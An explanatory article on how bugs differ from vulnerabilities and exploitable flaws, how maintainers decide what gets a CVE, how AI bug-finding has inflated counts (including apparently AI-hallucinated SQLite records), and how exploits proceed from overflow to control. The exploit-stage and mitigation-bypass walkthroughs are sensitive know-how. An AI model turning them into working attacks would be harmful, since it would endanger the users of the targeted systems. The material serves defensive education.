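# Software bugs, vulnerabilities and exploitable vulnerabilities, and what AI bug-finding means for security risk

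## What do bug, vulnerability, exploitable and risk mean?

A software bug is a defect that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended or specified. A vulnerability is a flaw in code, design or configuration that could let someone break a security rule of the system, for example by reading another user's files. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and attackers never use most of the vulnerabilities that researchers find. Whether an attacker can use a vulnerability depends on who can reach the flawed code, what permissions they start with and what other defences the system has.

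These distinctions matter more now that AI systems find bugs in large numbers. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what such systems have done so far, found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. The increase could mean much more danger, but it could also mean that people are fixing vulnerabilities that already existed.

### A small program with a bug

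A photo-sharing site might use a program to make thumbnails, which are small preview pictures. An image file begins with a header, a few bytes that describe what follows, and one field in the header gives the length of the picture data. The program below sets aside a 4,096-byte block of memory, called a buffer, for that data and then copies in as many bytes as the length field specifies.

```
header = read_header(file)
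n      = header.data_length      // the file supplies this number
buffer = allocate(4096)          // room for 4,096 bytes
copy(file, buffer, n)            // copies n bytes, whatever n is
draw_thumbnail(buffer)
```

If the length in the header is 3,000, the data fits. If it is 5,000, the last 904 bytes overwrite whatever the program keeps in the adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. The program lacks a one-line check that `n` is no greater than 4,096.

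### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependability, meaning how far people can justifiably rely on a computer system, have terms for the stages of this example. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes them as a causal chain. A *fault* is the cause of the problem, here the missing check. An *error* is a wrong state inside the running system, such as the 904 bytes of damaged memory. A *failure* occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service, such as when the site returns a garbled thumbnail or the program crashes.

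The chain can stop at any step. A fault stays dormant until an input activates it, which a 3,000-byte picture never does. An error can have no effect if the program overwrites the damaged bytes or never reads them again. So a program can contain a fault for years, and even produce errors daily, without its users seeing anything wrong.

Avižienis and colleagues fit security into the same scheme. They treat an attack as a malicious external fault, and a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external one to harm the system. They compare an intrusion to radiation that gets into a machine through missing shielding, because in both cases the outside event does damage only through a gap that was already there.

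Correctness, reliability and security differ in the thumbnail program. It is incorrect, since a correct program would either handle a 5,000-byte picture or refuse it. (Correctness usually means meeting the specification, though Avižienis and colleagues point out that the specification can itself be wrong, so that a program complies with it and still fails its users.) Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and the program could still be very reliable. If everyone who uses the site uploads small pictures, it could process ten million of them without a failure. Security concerns what happens when somebody chooses the input in order to do harm, and that person needs to create only one bad file.

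A long record of trouble-free use is therefore poor evidence of security. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are activated only by rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Testing and daily use have already exposed the faults that are easier to trigger. The rare conditions seldom arise by chance, which is good for reliability, but an attacker can try to create them deliberately.

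Whether a bug is a security bug depends on who controls the input as well as on the mistake itself. Microsoft's developer blog post *What makes a bug a security bug?* compares two fragments of C code that set aside room for three characters and then write a zero outside it. The first always writes the zero one position past the end, while the second takes the position from data the program has just read. The post classes both as bugs but only the second as a security bug, because an attacker can choose where the zero lands. The thumbnail program has the second kind of bug, since `n` comes from a file that a stranger may have written.

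### How people and machines look for bugs

Bug-finding tools work on different stages of the chain from fault to error to failure. A fuzzer is a program that rapidly feeds random or slightly altered inputs to another program and keeps the ones that make it crash. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep altering the inputs that reach new parts. Fuzzing alone would miss many overflows, because damaged memory often causes no visible failure. Testers therefore pair the fuzzer with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that the compiler builds into a test version of the program to halt it when it touches memory it should not. The fuzzer activates the fault, and the sanitizer exposes the error whether or not a failure would have followed. Static analyzers, another common type of tool, search the code for known patterns of mistakes without running it.

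An AI bug-finding agent also usually starts from the code. It is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, running in a loop with ordinary programming tools. It can open and search source files, compile and run the program, and use the output to choose its next step. In the thumbnail program, an agent might trace `n` back to the file, find no check on it, write a test image with a length of 5,000 and run the sanitizer version on that image. Lbath and colleagues use the word agent only for systems that plan and run the task themselves, not for those that advise a person or carry out very specific steps.

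They also separate discovering a flaw from validating it. The distinction is useful because fuzzers and static analyzers turn up large numbers of candidates, many of them false, and until recently human experts had to sort them. Validation means confirming or rejecting a candidate and, if it is real, producing a proof of vulnerability, which is “an input or procedure that shows that the flaw is real”. The 5,000-byte test image would qualify because it proves that the overflow happens, even though it doesn't show whether anyone could gain something by it.

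### The official definitions

The CVE Program maintains the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one a numbered entry, called a CVE record. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that “can be exploited”, harming confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (someone tampers with data) or availability (people entitled to use the system can't). The definition also covers any conditions or behaviours that allow “the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy”.

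The term weakness comes from a companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of mistake and is run by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes a weakness as a condition that in some circumstances “could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities”, and a vulnerability as a flaw “resulting from a weakness that can be exploited”. For example, trusting a length without checking it is a weakness, and the resulting flaw in one particular thumbnail program is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it. That vulnerability would get its own CVE record.

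NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* more broadly. Its online glossary lists more than a dozen definitions from the agency's publications. The main one includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, as well as in the system itself, if a threat source could exploit or trigger them. By that definition, an office that forgets to cancel former employees' accounts has a vulnerability, even though no product is at fault and no CVE record would exist. Other definitions are even broader. One reads, in full, “The inability to withstand adversity.” Another covers any mistake in software that “permits or causes an unintended behavior to occur”, which is a bug. Counting vulnerabilities by that last definition would produce a far larger number than the CVE Program's count.

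For counting flaws in software products, the CVE definition is the most useful of these because, under the program's rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. People often disagree about which flaws have a security impact. In *What is a Security Bug?* (2026), for example, a developer complains about ordinary bugs being labelled as critical vulnerabilities.

### From bug to vulnerability, link by link

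The official definitions don't explain how a mistake leads to harm. Bojanova (2024), in *Bugs Framework (BF)*, a NIST publication, does this with a formal model in which a vulnerability is a chain of weaknesses, each with a cause, an operation and a consequence. The first cause is a bug, a defect in the code or the specification (or, less often, a problem that starts in the hardware). The operation with the bug produces a wrong result, which becomes the bad input to the next operation, and so on until there is a final error that an attacker can exploit. Bojanova calls this bad input a "fault", which is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues call an error.

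One of Bojanova's worked examples is Heartbleed, a severe vulnerability with a 2014 CVE number in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. OpenSSL had a "heartbeat" feature in which one computer sent another a short message and a number stating its length, and the other sent the same data back. The code never compared the stated length with the real one. The main chain is shown below in the framework's notation, with the cause and the operation in brackets and the consequence after the arrow.

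```
⟨missing code, verify⟩     → inconsistent value
⟨wrong size, reposition⟩   → overbound pointer
⟨overbound pointer, read⟩  → buffer over-read
```

OpenSSL does not check that the length matches the data, so when the length is wrong, it reads past the end of the message and sends out whatever is there, up to 64 kilobytes per attack. The thumbnail program also uses a wrong length without checking it, but it writes past the end of its memory instead of reading past it.

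Bojanova adds a second, shorter chain to explain why the leaked memory sometimes held passwords and private encryption keys. The software had not cleared sensitive data from memory after use. The two chains converge, and in this model, fixing the bug at the start of either one would have prevented the secrets from leaking.

Fixing the original bug in the chain resolves the vulnerability. Bojanova explains in *BF Software Security Concepts* that fixing a later link usually only mitigates it, leaving the flaw in place but harder to exploit. Public databases do not always identify the original bug. NIST's US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) classifies Heartbleed as an out-of-bounds read, which is the last link, and omits the missing check that starts the chain.

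### Vulnerabilities without a coding bug

If a router ships with the password “admin”, anyone who guesses it can take over the router, even if its code works exactly as the programmers meant. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) page carries an older CVE definition that placed vulnerabilities in “the computational logic (e.g., code)” of a component, which doesn't fit this case well. The newer CVE rules have dropped that phrase and class insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they exempt well-documented changes that an authorised user makes later.

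CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists further sources of vulnerabilities on its *Vulnerability* page: design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. The CVE rules give an example of a changing environment: faster computers have made some old encryption methods breakable, so software that was sound when it was written has become vulnerable without any change to its code. Avižienis and colleagues would still call an operator's wrong setting a fault, and they allow for vulnerabilities that developers leave in deliberately to save money or make a product easier to use. A person or AI agent searching source code will not find a wrong setting that someone makes on the customer's premises.

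### Four meanings of “exploitable”

The CVE and CWE definitions both rely on the phrase "can be exploited" without specifying by whom or on which machine. A writer who calls a flaw exploitable may be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that the flaw is exploitable in principle, meaning that someone has studied the code and concluded that an attacker could use the mistake. This is enough for a CVE record, because the organisation that assigns the number needs only reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists. Nobody has to have built an attack.

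A stronger claim is that someone has demonstrated an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have, such as control of the machine. This goes well beyond making the program crash. Lbath and colleagues accept either kind of evidence as a proof of vulnerability. That suits their purpose of establishing whether flaws are real, but it means a figure for “validated” vulnerabilities is not a count of working exploits. Researchers also often demonstrate exploits on machines they set up themselves, sometimes without the defences a real target would have.

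A further claim is that an attacker can exploit the flaw in this deployment. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from an instance, which is one specific installation of it, and compares this to the difference between a model of car and the particular car in someone's driveway. A magazine that makes thumbnails only from its own photographers' pictures may run the same flawed code as a site that takes uploads from the public, but only the site lets strangers send pictures to that code. In the strict sense, an “exploitable vulnerability” is a vulnerability that an attacker with stated access can use to do harm in a stated deployment.

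Last, attackers may already have exploited the flaw in the wild, meaning there is recorded evidence of its use in a real attack. The law has begun to treat such flaws separately. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an “actively exploited” vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The United States uses a similar category, the “known exploited” vulnerability, and both categories depend on somebody noticing the attack. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) discusses the two together.

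Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Attackers may use a flaw long before any researcher demonstrates an exploit for it, or even knows that it exists. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on such unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. An absence of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Similarly, attacks on one company's servers do not establish that the same flaw can be used against another company that has switched off the affected feature.

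### Risk

Even a flaw that attackers can exploit in a given deployment may matter a great deal or hardly at all. NIST describes risk as the extent to which a possible event threatens someone, and makes it depend on how much harm the event would do and how likely it is. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = likelihood of harm × size of harm

Two hypothetical websites run identical copies of the flawed thumbnail program. One belongs to a hospital and holds medical images. An intrusion there would cost $2 million, and the chance of one in a given year is 3 per cent, so the expected loss is $60,000 a year. The other belongs to a hobbyist and would cost $500 to rebuild. It faces the same 3 per cent chance, so its expected loss is $15 a year. If the hospital leaves the bug in place but moves the program to an isolated machine, cutting the yearly chance of harm to 0.1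 per cent, its expected loss falls to $2,000 a year.

Real likelihoods are much harder to find than these invented ones, and multiplying likelihood by loss can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance. The formula is still useful for showing what a count of vulnerabilities leaves out. CVSS severity scores, which are published and run from 0 to 10, don't supply that missing information on their own, because they rate a flaw in general rather than a particular owner's chance of loss. Risk can also change while the software stays the same, because harm becomes more likely when a criminal group learns of a flaw. It becomes less likely if the owner learns of the flaw first and installs a fix.

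## When does a bug count as a security vulnerability?

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, have to sort incoming bug reports into vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs. Many count a bug as a vulnerability if it lets someone cross a security boundary, though the exact test varies. A security boundary is a separation that the system is supposed to enforce between parties or programs with different permissions, such as two people who share a computer.

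Microsoft publishes its version of the test for Windows. It first decides whether a flaw violates “the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature”, and then whether the flaw is severe enough to deserve a security update. If either answer is no, Microsoft normally issues no update and only considers a fix for a later version of Windows. A 2018 draft of the test referred more plainly to “a promise made by a security boundary”, according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018).

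Microsoft names ten boundaries, including those between users, between programs and between a website and the rest of the machine. The list leaves out some familiar protections, such as User Account Control, the window that asks for consent before a program changes the system. Microsoft treats it as only an extra layer of defence, so by default it doesn't issue a security update when someone finds a way round it. When Microsoft (2018) published the criteria, it said it wanted researchers to know which kinds of report it intended to act on.

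### Who controls the input, and what do they gain?

To apply the test, a maintainer needs to know who controls the input that triggers the bug, what that person could already do, and what the bug adds. Microsoft's developer blog post on security bugs gives the example of a file system that corrupts a file while its owner is working on it. This is a bad bug, but not a security bug. It would be a security bug if one user could make the file system corrupt another user's file, even though the damage to the file may be identical.

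The thumbnail program from the previous section gets different verdicts depending on where the picture comes from:

| Who supplies the picture | What they could already do | What the overflow might add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner of a laptop, from their own camera | Anything their account allows | Nothing | Ordinary bug |
| A stranger whose picture the owner downloads | Nothing on the laptop | The owner's permissions | Vulnerability |
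| A stranger who uploads to a website | Upload pictures, see public pages | Control of the program, other users' pictures | Vulnerability |
| The website's administrator | Read, change or delete everything on the server | Nothing | Ordinary bug |

The downloaded picture is the easiest case to misjudge. The owner is allowed to download and open it, but the stranger who made the file chose the number in its length field. So "opens only their own files" has to mean files that nobody else could have made or altered, which excludes a picture that a friend forwards by email.

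The developers of SQLite, a small database engine that many applications contain, use the same reasoning to dismiss most of the CVE records about their software. They contrast SQLite, which normally takes its commands from the application around it, with libjpeg, an image-reading library that routinely handles files from strangers. An attacker who can send SQLite any command can already tie up the machine with legal ones, so a bug that also lets them crash SQLite adds nothing. The developers make an exception for the Chrome and Safari browsers, which let unknown web pages send commands to SQLite.

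The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet, apply the same logic to attacks that trick someone into running a harmful curl command. An attacker who can do that could also trick the victim into running a command that erases the disk. This reasoning works only as far as the maintainers know how people use their software.

### When a crash is a security problem

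A reliability bug becomes a security problem when an outsider can decide when a service fails. If a command-line thumbnail tool crashes on a bad picture, its user loses a few seconds. But if the same code runs on a server and a stranger can crash it at will, they can keep everyone else from using the service, which is called a denial-of-service attack.

Microsoft's severity ratings follow this distinction. A flaw that lets an anonymous attacker disable a Windows Server service with a few packets of data is Important, the second-highest of four ratings. A Word document that crashes the whole computer is Moderate, and a JPEG that crashes a photo viewer is Low. The rating also depends on the attacker's effort. An attack on a server falls to Moderate if the attacker has to keep connections open to sustain it. According to *not a security issue* (2026), the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript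 programs on servers, similarly require evidence that a small effort by the attacker uses up a disproportionate amount of the victim's resources.

Maintainers disagree about whose job it is to keep a service running. The developer Michael Sweet argues in *What is a Security Bug?* that a library cannot suffer denial of service because it doesn't provide a service. In his view, the right limits on memory and time for a request depend on the server that uses the library, so the server has to set them. But he thinks crashes from buffer overflows or division by zero should get CVE records, because they can be exploitable in unpredictable ways. The SQLite developers are less concerned about division by zero. curl's maintainers generally don't count a crash caused by a malicious server as a vulnerability if nothing worse follows, because such a server can already stall or send endless data, and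 they expect applications to survive an ordinary crash.

When the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, detects certain internal mistakes, it usually logs a warning and carries on. A setting called `panic_on_warn` makes it stop the whole machine instead. Kroah-Hartman (2026) explains in *Linux CVE assignment process* that a few billion devices use this setting, so the kernel team assigns a CVE number to every fix for a warning that a user can trigger. Kroah-Hartman writes that the kernel's CVE total would drop greatly without the setting.

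Fixes for bugs that destroy people's files, however, get no CVE number. Kroah-Hartman thinks they should, but reads the CVE definition as forbidding it. That definition does include harm to integrity, and *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) listed data corruption among the problems to look for. Jones and Kroah-Hartman are on the same three-person team, so either the team has changed its reading of the definition or its members never fully agreed on one.

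### Administrators, misused libraries and test builds

Microsoft says a memory error that only an administrator can trigger has no security concerns "by definition" and is a reliability issue, since an administrator can already switch off security features and remove updates. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, has the same rule for root, the all-powerful account on a Linux machine. But an administrator's rights may end at a boundary between systems. For example, someone who rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with other customers, may be its administrator and still have no rights over the host, the real machine it runs on. Microsoft gives a Critical rating to a flaw that lets such a renter run code on the host.

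An apparent bug in a library may be a mistake by a programmer who uses the library. Suppose the thumbnail program's `copy` function came from a library whose instructions told callers to check the length first. The missing check would then be the thumbnail program's bug, and any CVE record should name that program. Sweet and curl's maintainers both take this view of callers who ignore the documentation, though curl's maintainers admit that people can disagree about what their documentation means. CVE records don't always follow this rule. One from 2025 concerns a crash in SQLite that occurs when a program passes out-of-range values to a configuration function. The SQLite developers changed the code anyway.

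Some crashes in test builds, the versions that programmers compile for their own use, come from code that users never run. SQLite has one CVE record for a memory error that exists only when a debugging option is on, and another for a bug in a development version that was never officially released. The curl and kernel teams don't count bugs that appear only in debugging features as vulnerabilities. The boundary test supports this policy, because no real deployment should be exposed to them.

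Other test-build crashes reveal a problem in the released program. A sanitizer may stop the test version at a memory error that also occurs, unreported, in the released version. Failed assertions are harder to judge. An assertion is a check that stops the program when one of its author's assumptions is false. The released version often omits the check and keeps running, which may be harmless or may damage memory, so someone has to examine each case.

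### Too many CVE records or too few?

Sweet thinks people already label far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Researchers increasingly need published CVE records or cash rewards to justify their time. A reporter can make a weak case look official by finding a similar entry in CWE, a catalogue of weakness types, and presenting the match as proof of a critical vulnerability. Sweet wants the reporter to show that someone could exploit the particular bug. Needless records interrupt other development because every security update sets off an emergency response.

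SQLite's developers make a similar complaint, and their list of CVE records supports it. They mark sixteen of the records as not describing a bug in SQLite. Six of those, all from 2026, appear to be AI hallucinations, and several others concern separate products that use SQLite or include "SQLite" in their names. Two further records describe a single flaw.

The Linux kernel team took the opposite approach when it gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers in February 2024. The kernel documentation's *CVEs* page says that “almost any bug might be exploitable” at the level where the kernel operates, and that the danger is often not evident when a developer fixes the bug. The team therefore errs on the side of assigning a number.

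Jones adds that the team cannot judge severity without knowing how the software is deployed. A flaw that nobody can reach on one device may be easy to exploit on another, and a minor flaw can serve as one step in a larger attack. The old system also gave companies a false sense of security. Many installed only the fixes that had CVE numbers and missed hundreds of others that affected security. Jones admits to this habit “to a point”.

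The kernel team doesn't number every fix. Between February and June 2024 it assigned 863 CVE numbers to a set of 16,514 changes, about 5 per cent, and withdrew 65 numbers after objections. Its three members review fixes separately, and a fix now needs two votes to get a number. Even so, kernel CVE records went from about 20 a month to about 60 a week, according to *Linux CVE workgroup* (Melotti, 2025). This roughly thirteenfold increase came with a change in who assigned the numbers and by what rule, not with a thirteenfold increase in bugs.

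The team lets users decide which records matter. Each record lists the affected files and versions, so users can filter out those that don't apply to them. Kroah-Hartman estimates that only about ten a week apply to a typical system. A cloud provider that can't simply restart its machines still has to decide whether to ignore each relevant fix, copy it into an older kernel or apply it while the machine runs.

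The policy's critics include some of the kernel's own developers. The German technology site heise reported complaints that many of the first 3,375 or so records were for bugs that weren't real vulnerabilities; the team had withdrawn about a hundred of the records. Peter Gutmann (2026) suggested on a security mailing list that the policy was “malicious compliance”, meaning obeying a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. He was responding to *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, in which Schaumann (2026) counted 432 new records in about 31 hours that July and concluded that ranking kernel changes one by one was no longer feasible.

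Kroah-Hartman attributed the July burst of CVE records to the team clearing a backlog after six weeks of conferences and holidays, according to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*. The date of a CVE record can therefore depend on when a reviewer returned to work. Kroah-Hartman also said that language models were finding a growing number of problems, and expected at least 18 difficult months.

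The kernel developers are much stricter about the bug reports they receive. In May 2026 Willy Tarreau (2026) proposed written rules on what counts as a security bug, because automated tools were producing a growing number of security reports, most of which should have been reported as regular bugs. The resulting threat model excludes, among other things, anything that requires root, crashes from deliberately malformed disk images, and leaks of small pieces of memory that the attacker can't choose. The rules still leave room for argument. When one developer pointed out that the promise of a "fair share" of resources could turn an unfair scheduler into a security bug, Kroah-Hartman replied, "please use your best judgement".

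The strict rules and the generous numbering are compatible because they apply at different times. A report marked as a security bug goes to a small private group before a fix exists, and each false alarm takes up the group's time. The team assigns a CVE number after it has released the fix, when the greater danger is that someone will skip an update they need. Sweet's objection is stronger for software with a few well-understood uses than for a kernel that runs on almost everything, though users still have a lot of sorting to do under the kernel's policy.

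### What happened to the 112 Firefox reports

In early 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks using its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that they scanned nearly 6,000 source files and submitted 112 unique reports. As a result, Mozilla issued 22 CVE records and rated 14 of the vulnerabilities high-severity.

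Anthropic's researchers had begun by checking each crash by hand, but Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk, even when they weren't confident that a crash had security implications, so the total of 112 reports was not a count of claimed vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes the other 90 as “90 other bugs” and says that developers had fixed most of them. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes them as non-security issues such as crashes and logic errors. Security Boulevard's *112 or 22 to 2*, by contrast, presents the 112 as “possible bugs” of which engineers confirmed 22 as real vulnerabilities, which could suggest that the other 90 were false alarms.

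The figure of 14 also depends on policy. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test whether an attacker could use a bug. Mozilla rates a bug "high" if a sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, and assumes as a precaution that any of these could be exploitable with enough effort. This leaves more time to find and fix bugs, but it means that a bug can be rated "high" without anyone having demonstrated an attack.

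Mozilla gave each vulnerability from Anthropic its own CVE number because it came from outside, but it groups the bugs that its own staff find. For Firefox 150, a later release, three CVE records covered 316 such bugs (154, 55 and 107). Anthropic's 22 vulnerabilities therefore account for about seven times as many CVE records as those 316 bugs. Mozilla says some browser makers assign no CVE numbers to bugs they find themselves, so the same work at another company might have added nothing to the public total.

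The kernel team would probably have counted the Firefox reports differently too. Some of the less serious ones were assertion failures, which resemble the warnings that get a CVE number in Linux whenever a user can trigger them. The number of vulnerabilities therefore depends partly on each project's policy for what counts as one, which matters when interpreting the growth in CVE records during 2026.

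## What does it take to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit?

The effort needed to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit varies widely. For some flaws, an attacker needs only to trigger the mistake, but for most memory errors, the crash that a bug-finder reports is just an early step.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test of how well AI systems build exploits, divides the work into five stages. The attacker must get the flawed code to run, trigger the flaw, turn it into a limited ability to read or write memory, extend that ability to the program's whole memory, and take control. Lee and Brumley designed the stages for V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, but much the same steps apply to the thumbnail program.

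### From a crash to control

The first two stages are easy here. An attacker uploads the 5,000-byte picture, and its last 904 bytes overflow the buffer. If those bytes overwrite something the program needs, the program will probably crash. A crash may be enough for an attacker who wants to take the site offline, but not for one who wants other users' pictures, because a crashed program can't fetch them.

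To get further, the attacker needs to do more precise damage. They already control what the 904 bytes contain, since the bytes come from the picture file, but they can't choose where the bytes go, which is always directly after the buffer. Suppose the program happens to keep a pointer there, meaning a number that gives the location of something else in memory, and uses it to decide where to write the finished thumbnail. The attacker can then replace the pointer with a number of their own. (If something else normally sits after the buffer, uploading other pictures first may rearrange the memory.)

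The program now writes the thumbnail wherever the attacker's number points. The thumbnail's contents also come from the attacker's picture, so the attacker chooses both what the program writes and where. Security researchers call this kind of ability a primitive. This one is much more powerful than the original overflow, which could only overwrite memory next to the buffer.

In the last stage, the attacker overwrites a value that affects what the program does or allows. They could replace the address of the code that the program will run next, so that it runs code of their choice. Or they could mount a data-only attack, which leaves the program's code alone and changes data such as the record of which user is logged in.

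Real exploits are often less orderly. *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) maps the known ways of exploiting memory errors as a graph in which each step gives the attacker a new ability or new knowledge. Attackers often repeat the same steps, for instance using one error to learn an address and another to write to it. The amount of control a flaw gives at the start also matters. Jurczyk (2015) describes a flaw in font-handling code, affecting both Adobe Reader and the Windows kernel, that gave attackers extremely powerful control from the outset.

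### What each defence blocks

Adding the missing length check would stop the thumbnail attack before it did any damage. A memory-safe language would make a similar check automatically. The other defences below leave the overflow in place and interfere with a later stage of the attack.

| Defence | How it works | Stage it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language, such as Rust | Prevents reads and writes outside the buffer | Triggering the flaw | Code that programmers exempt from some checks; mistakes that don't involve memory |
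| Guard page | Places forbidden memory after a block, so an overflow crashes the program | Gaining a limited ability | Blocks that have no guard page |
| Memory tagging | Gives neighbouring blocks different secret tags and stops any access with the wrong one | Gaining a limited ability | Overflows within a single block; tags that an attacker learns or guesses |
| Stack canary | Places a secret value before a function's return address and checks it before the function returns | Taking control | Overflows in other areas of memory |
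| Address randomisation (ASLR) | Puts code and data at unpredictable locations | Extending the ability and taking control | Flaws that reveal an address |
| Sandbox | Restricts what the program may do, even under an attacker's control | Reaching the rest of the system | Flaws in the sandbox or the operating system |

A canary would not help the thumbnail program, because canaries protect the stack, where each function keeps temporary data and the address to return to when it finishes. The program's `allocate` function takes memory from the heap instead. Memory tagging would stop the overflow as soon as it reached the neighbouring block. ASLR would not stop the overflow, but the attacker wouldn't know which address to put in the pointer, and a wrong guess would probably crash the program.

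ASLR works only while the addresses stay secret. If a second flaw reveals one address, the attacker can often work out others, because items in the same region of memory usually keep the same relative positions. Researchers can take a long time to find the limits of such defences. According to Jacobs and colleagues, it took more than a decade to show that randising a program's code could not, on its own, stop attackers from reusing that code.

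Jacobs and colleagues checked 40 defences against their graph. Those that prevent memory errors at the start mostly held up under their own assumptions, while many that act later in an attack relied on other protections. For example, defences that only guard the addresses of code work only if attackers can't overwrite the code itself, but on modern graphics chips they can. Safe Rust, the part of the language with full checks, was one of the few defences that blocked every attack path in the graph without other protections. But many programs combine Rust with older C code, and an error in the C code can corrupt data that the Rust code relies on.

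*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google found one memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust vulnerability closely resembles the thumbnail bug. It was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, which reads image files, and Google fixed it before any public release. Further analysis showed that an attacker couldn't have exploited it on phones with Android's standard memory allocator, because a guard page would have turned the overflow into a crash.

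A sandbox matters once the attacker has taken over the program. If the thumbnail program could only read one picture and write one thumbnail, an attacker who controlled it would still need another flaw to reach anyone else's pictures. The sandbox also has to be switched on. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2026), found that an audio decoder on the Pixel 9 phone lacked a policy restricting its requests to the operating system, although Android's public source code includes one.

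Standard defences stop many attacks. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built exploits with defences such as ASLR switched off. When the defences were switched on, most of those exploits failed, though some still worked.

### When triggering the flaw is the exploit

The stages above apply to memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. A logic flaw is a mistake in the rules that a program follows. Suppose the photo site checks that visitors are logged in but doesn't check whether the private picture they ask for is theirs. Anyone with an account could see another user's picture by changing the number in a picture's web address. The request that triggers the flaw also delivers the picture, so the attacker has nothing more to build.

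Canaries, ASLR and memory tagging don't stop this attack, because the program is running the code its programmers wrote. Translating the site into Rust would reproduce the mistake. A sandbox wouldn't help much either if the program needs access to everyone's pictures to do its job. *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a Portland State University course page, similarly treats access control as a question of policy (who may do what) and memory corruption as a gap between how programmers think their code behaves and what the processor does.

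A proof of vulnerability therefore shows much more for some flaws than for others. The natural way to prove that the permission check is missing is to fetch somebody else's picture, which is already an exploit. The 5,000-byte image proves only that an attacker can complete the first two stages.

The distinction has exceptions. Heartbleed was a memory-safety flaw, but it needed almost none of the later stages because the server sent the contents of its memory straight to the attacker. Logic flaws can be hard to use if they only give access to something of little value. Even so, defences against memory corruption address a shrinking share of vulnerabilities on some systems. Vander Stoep reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The rest include logic flaws, though not all of them are as easy to exploit as a missing permission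 check.

### Exploits as programs

A missing check can give an attacker surprising power. Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, explains this by treating an exploit as a kind of program. Exploit writers already used the term "weird machine", which, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, referred to finding a machine inside the target and programming it with carefully crafted inputs.

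Dullien starts from the machine the programmer has in mind, which has a set of meaningful states and rules for moving between them when input arrives. For example, the thumbnail program might be waiting for a picture or holding one it has read correctly. But the program runs on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold far more combinations of values than the programmer intended. Dullien calls a combination a "weird state" if it has no place in the design, even as a brief intermediate step.

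A bug can let an attacker put a program into a weird state, in which the code runs as usual but on values it wasn't designed to handle. Each further input changes those values again. In effect, the code becomes the instruction set of a new computer, called the weird machine, which the attacker programs through inputs. Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a good starting state, entering the weird state and programming the weird machine until it breaks a security rule of the original system.

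Nobody designed or documented this instruction set, so the attacker has to discover what it can do. A more complex target usually offers more instructions. Dullien argues that a mitigation against one attack technique is like a ban on one idiom in a programming language, because an attacker may need to find a substitute only once and can then reuse it. He prefers mitigations that detect many kinds of weird state and quickly stop the program. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) proposes a different definition of weird machines that also covers access control and attacks in which the attacker infers secrets from how long a computation takes.

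Dullien also proves that one very small program is unexploitable under stated conditions. The program is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. It reveals a secret only to someone who sends the matching password, and then deletes the pair. The attacker may pause the server once, flip any single bit in its memory outside seven protected cells, and let it continue. Dullien analyzes two versions of the server against this attacker.

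One version uses a linked list, in which each record contains the location of the next. The attacker stores password-secret pairs around the victim's and flips a bit so that one location is off by one. The server then misreads the following record, treating one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When it deletes the misread record, it overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret. The server follows only paths that exist in its own code, so a defence that looks for diverted execution would not detect the attack.

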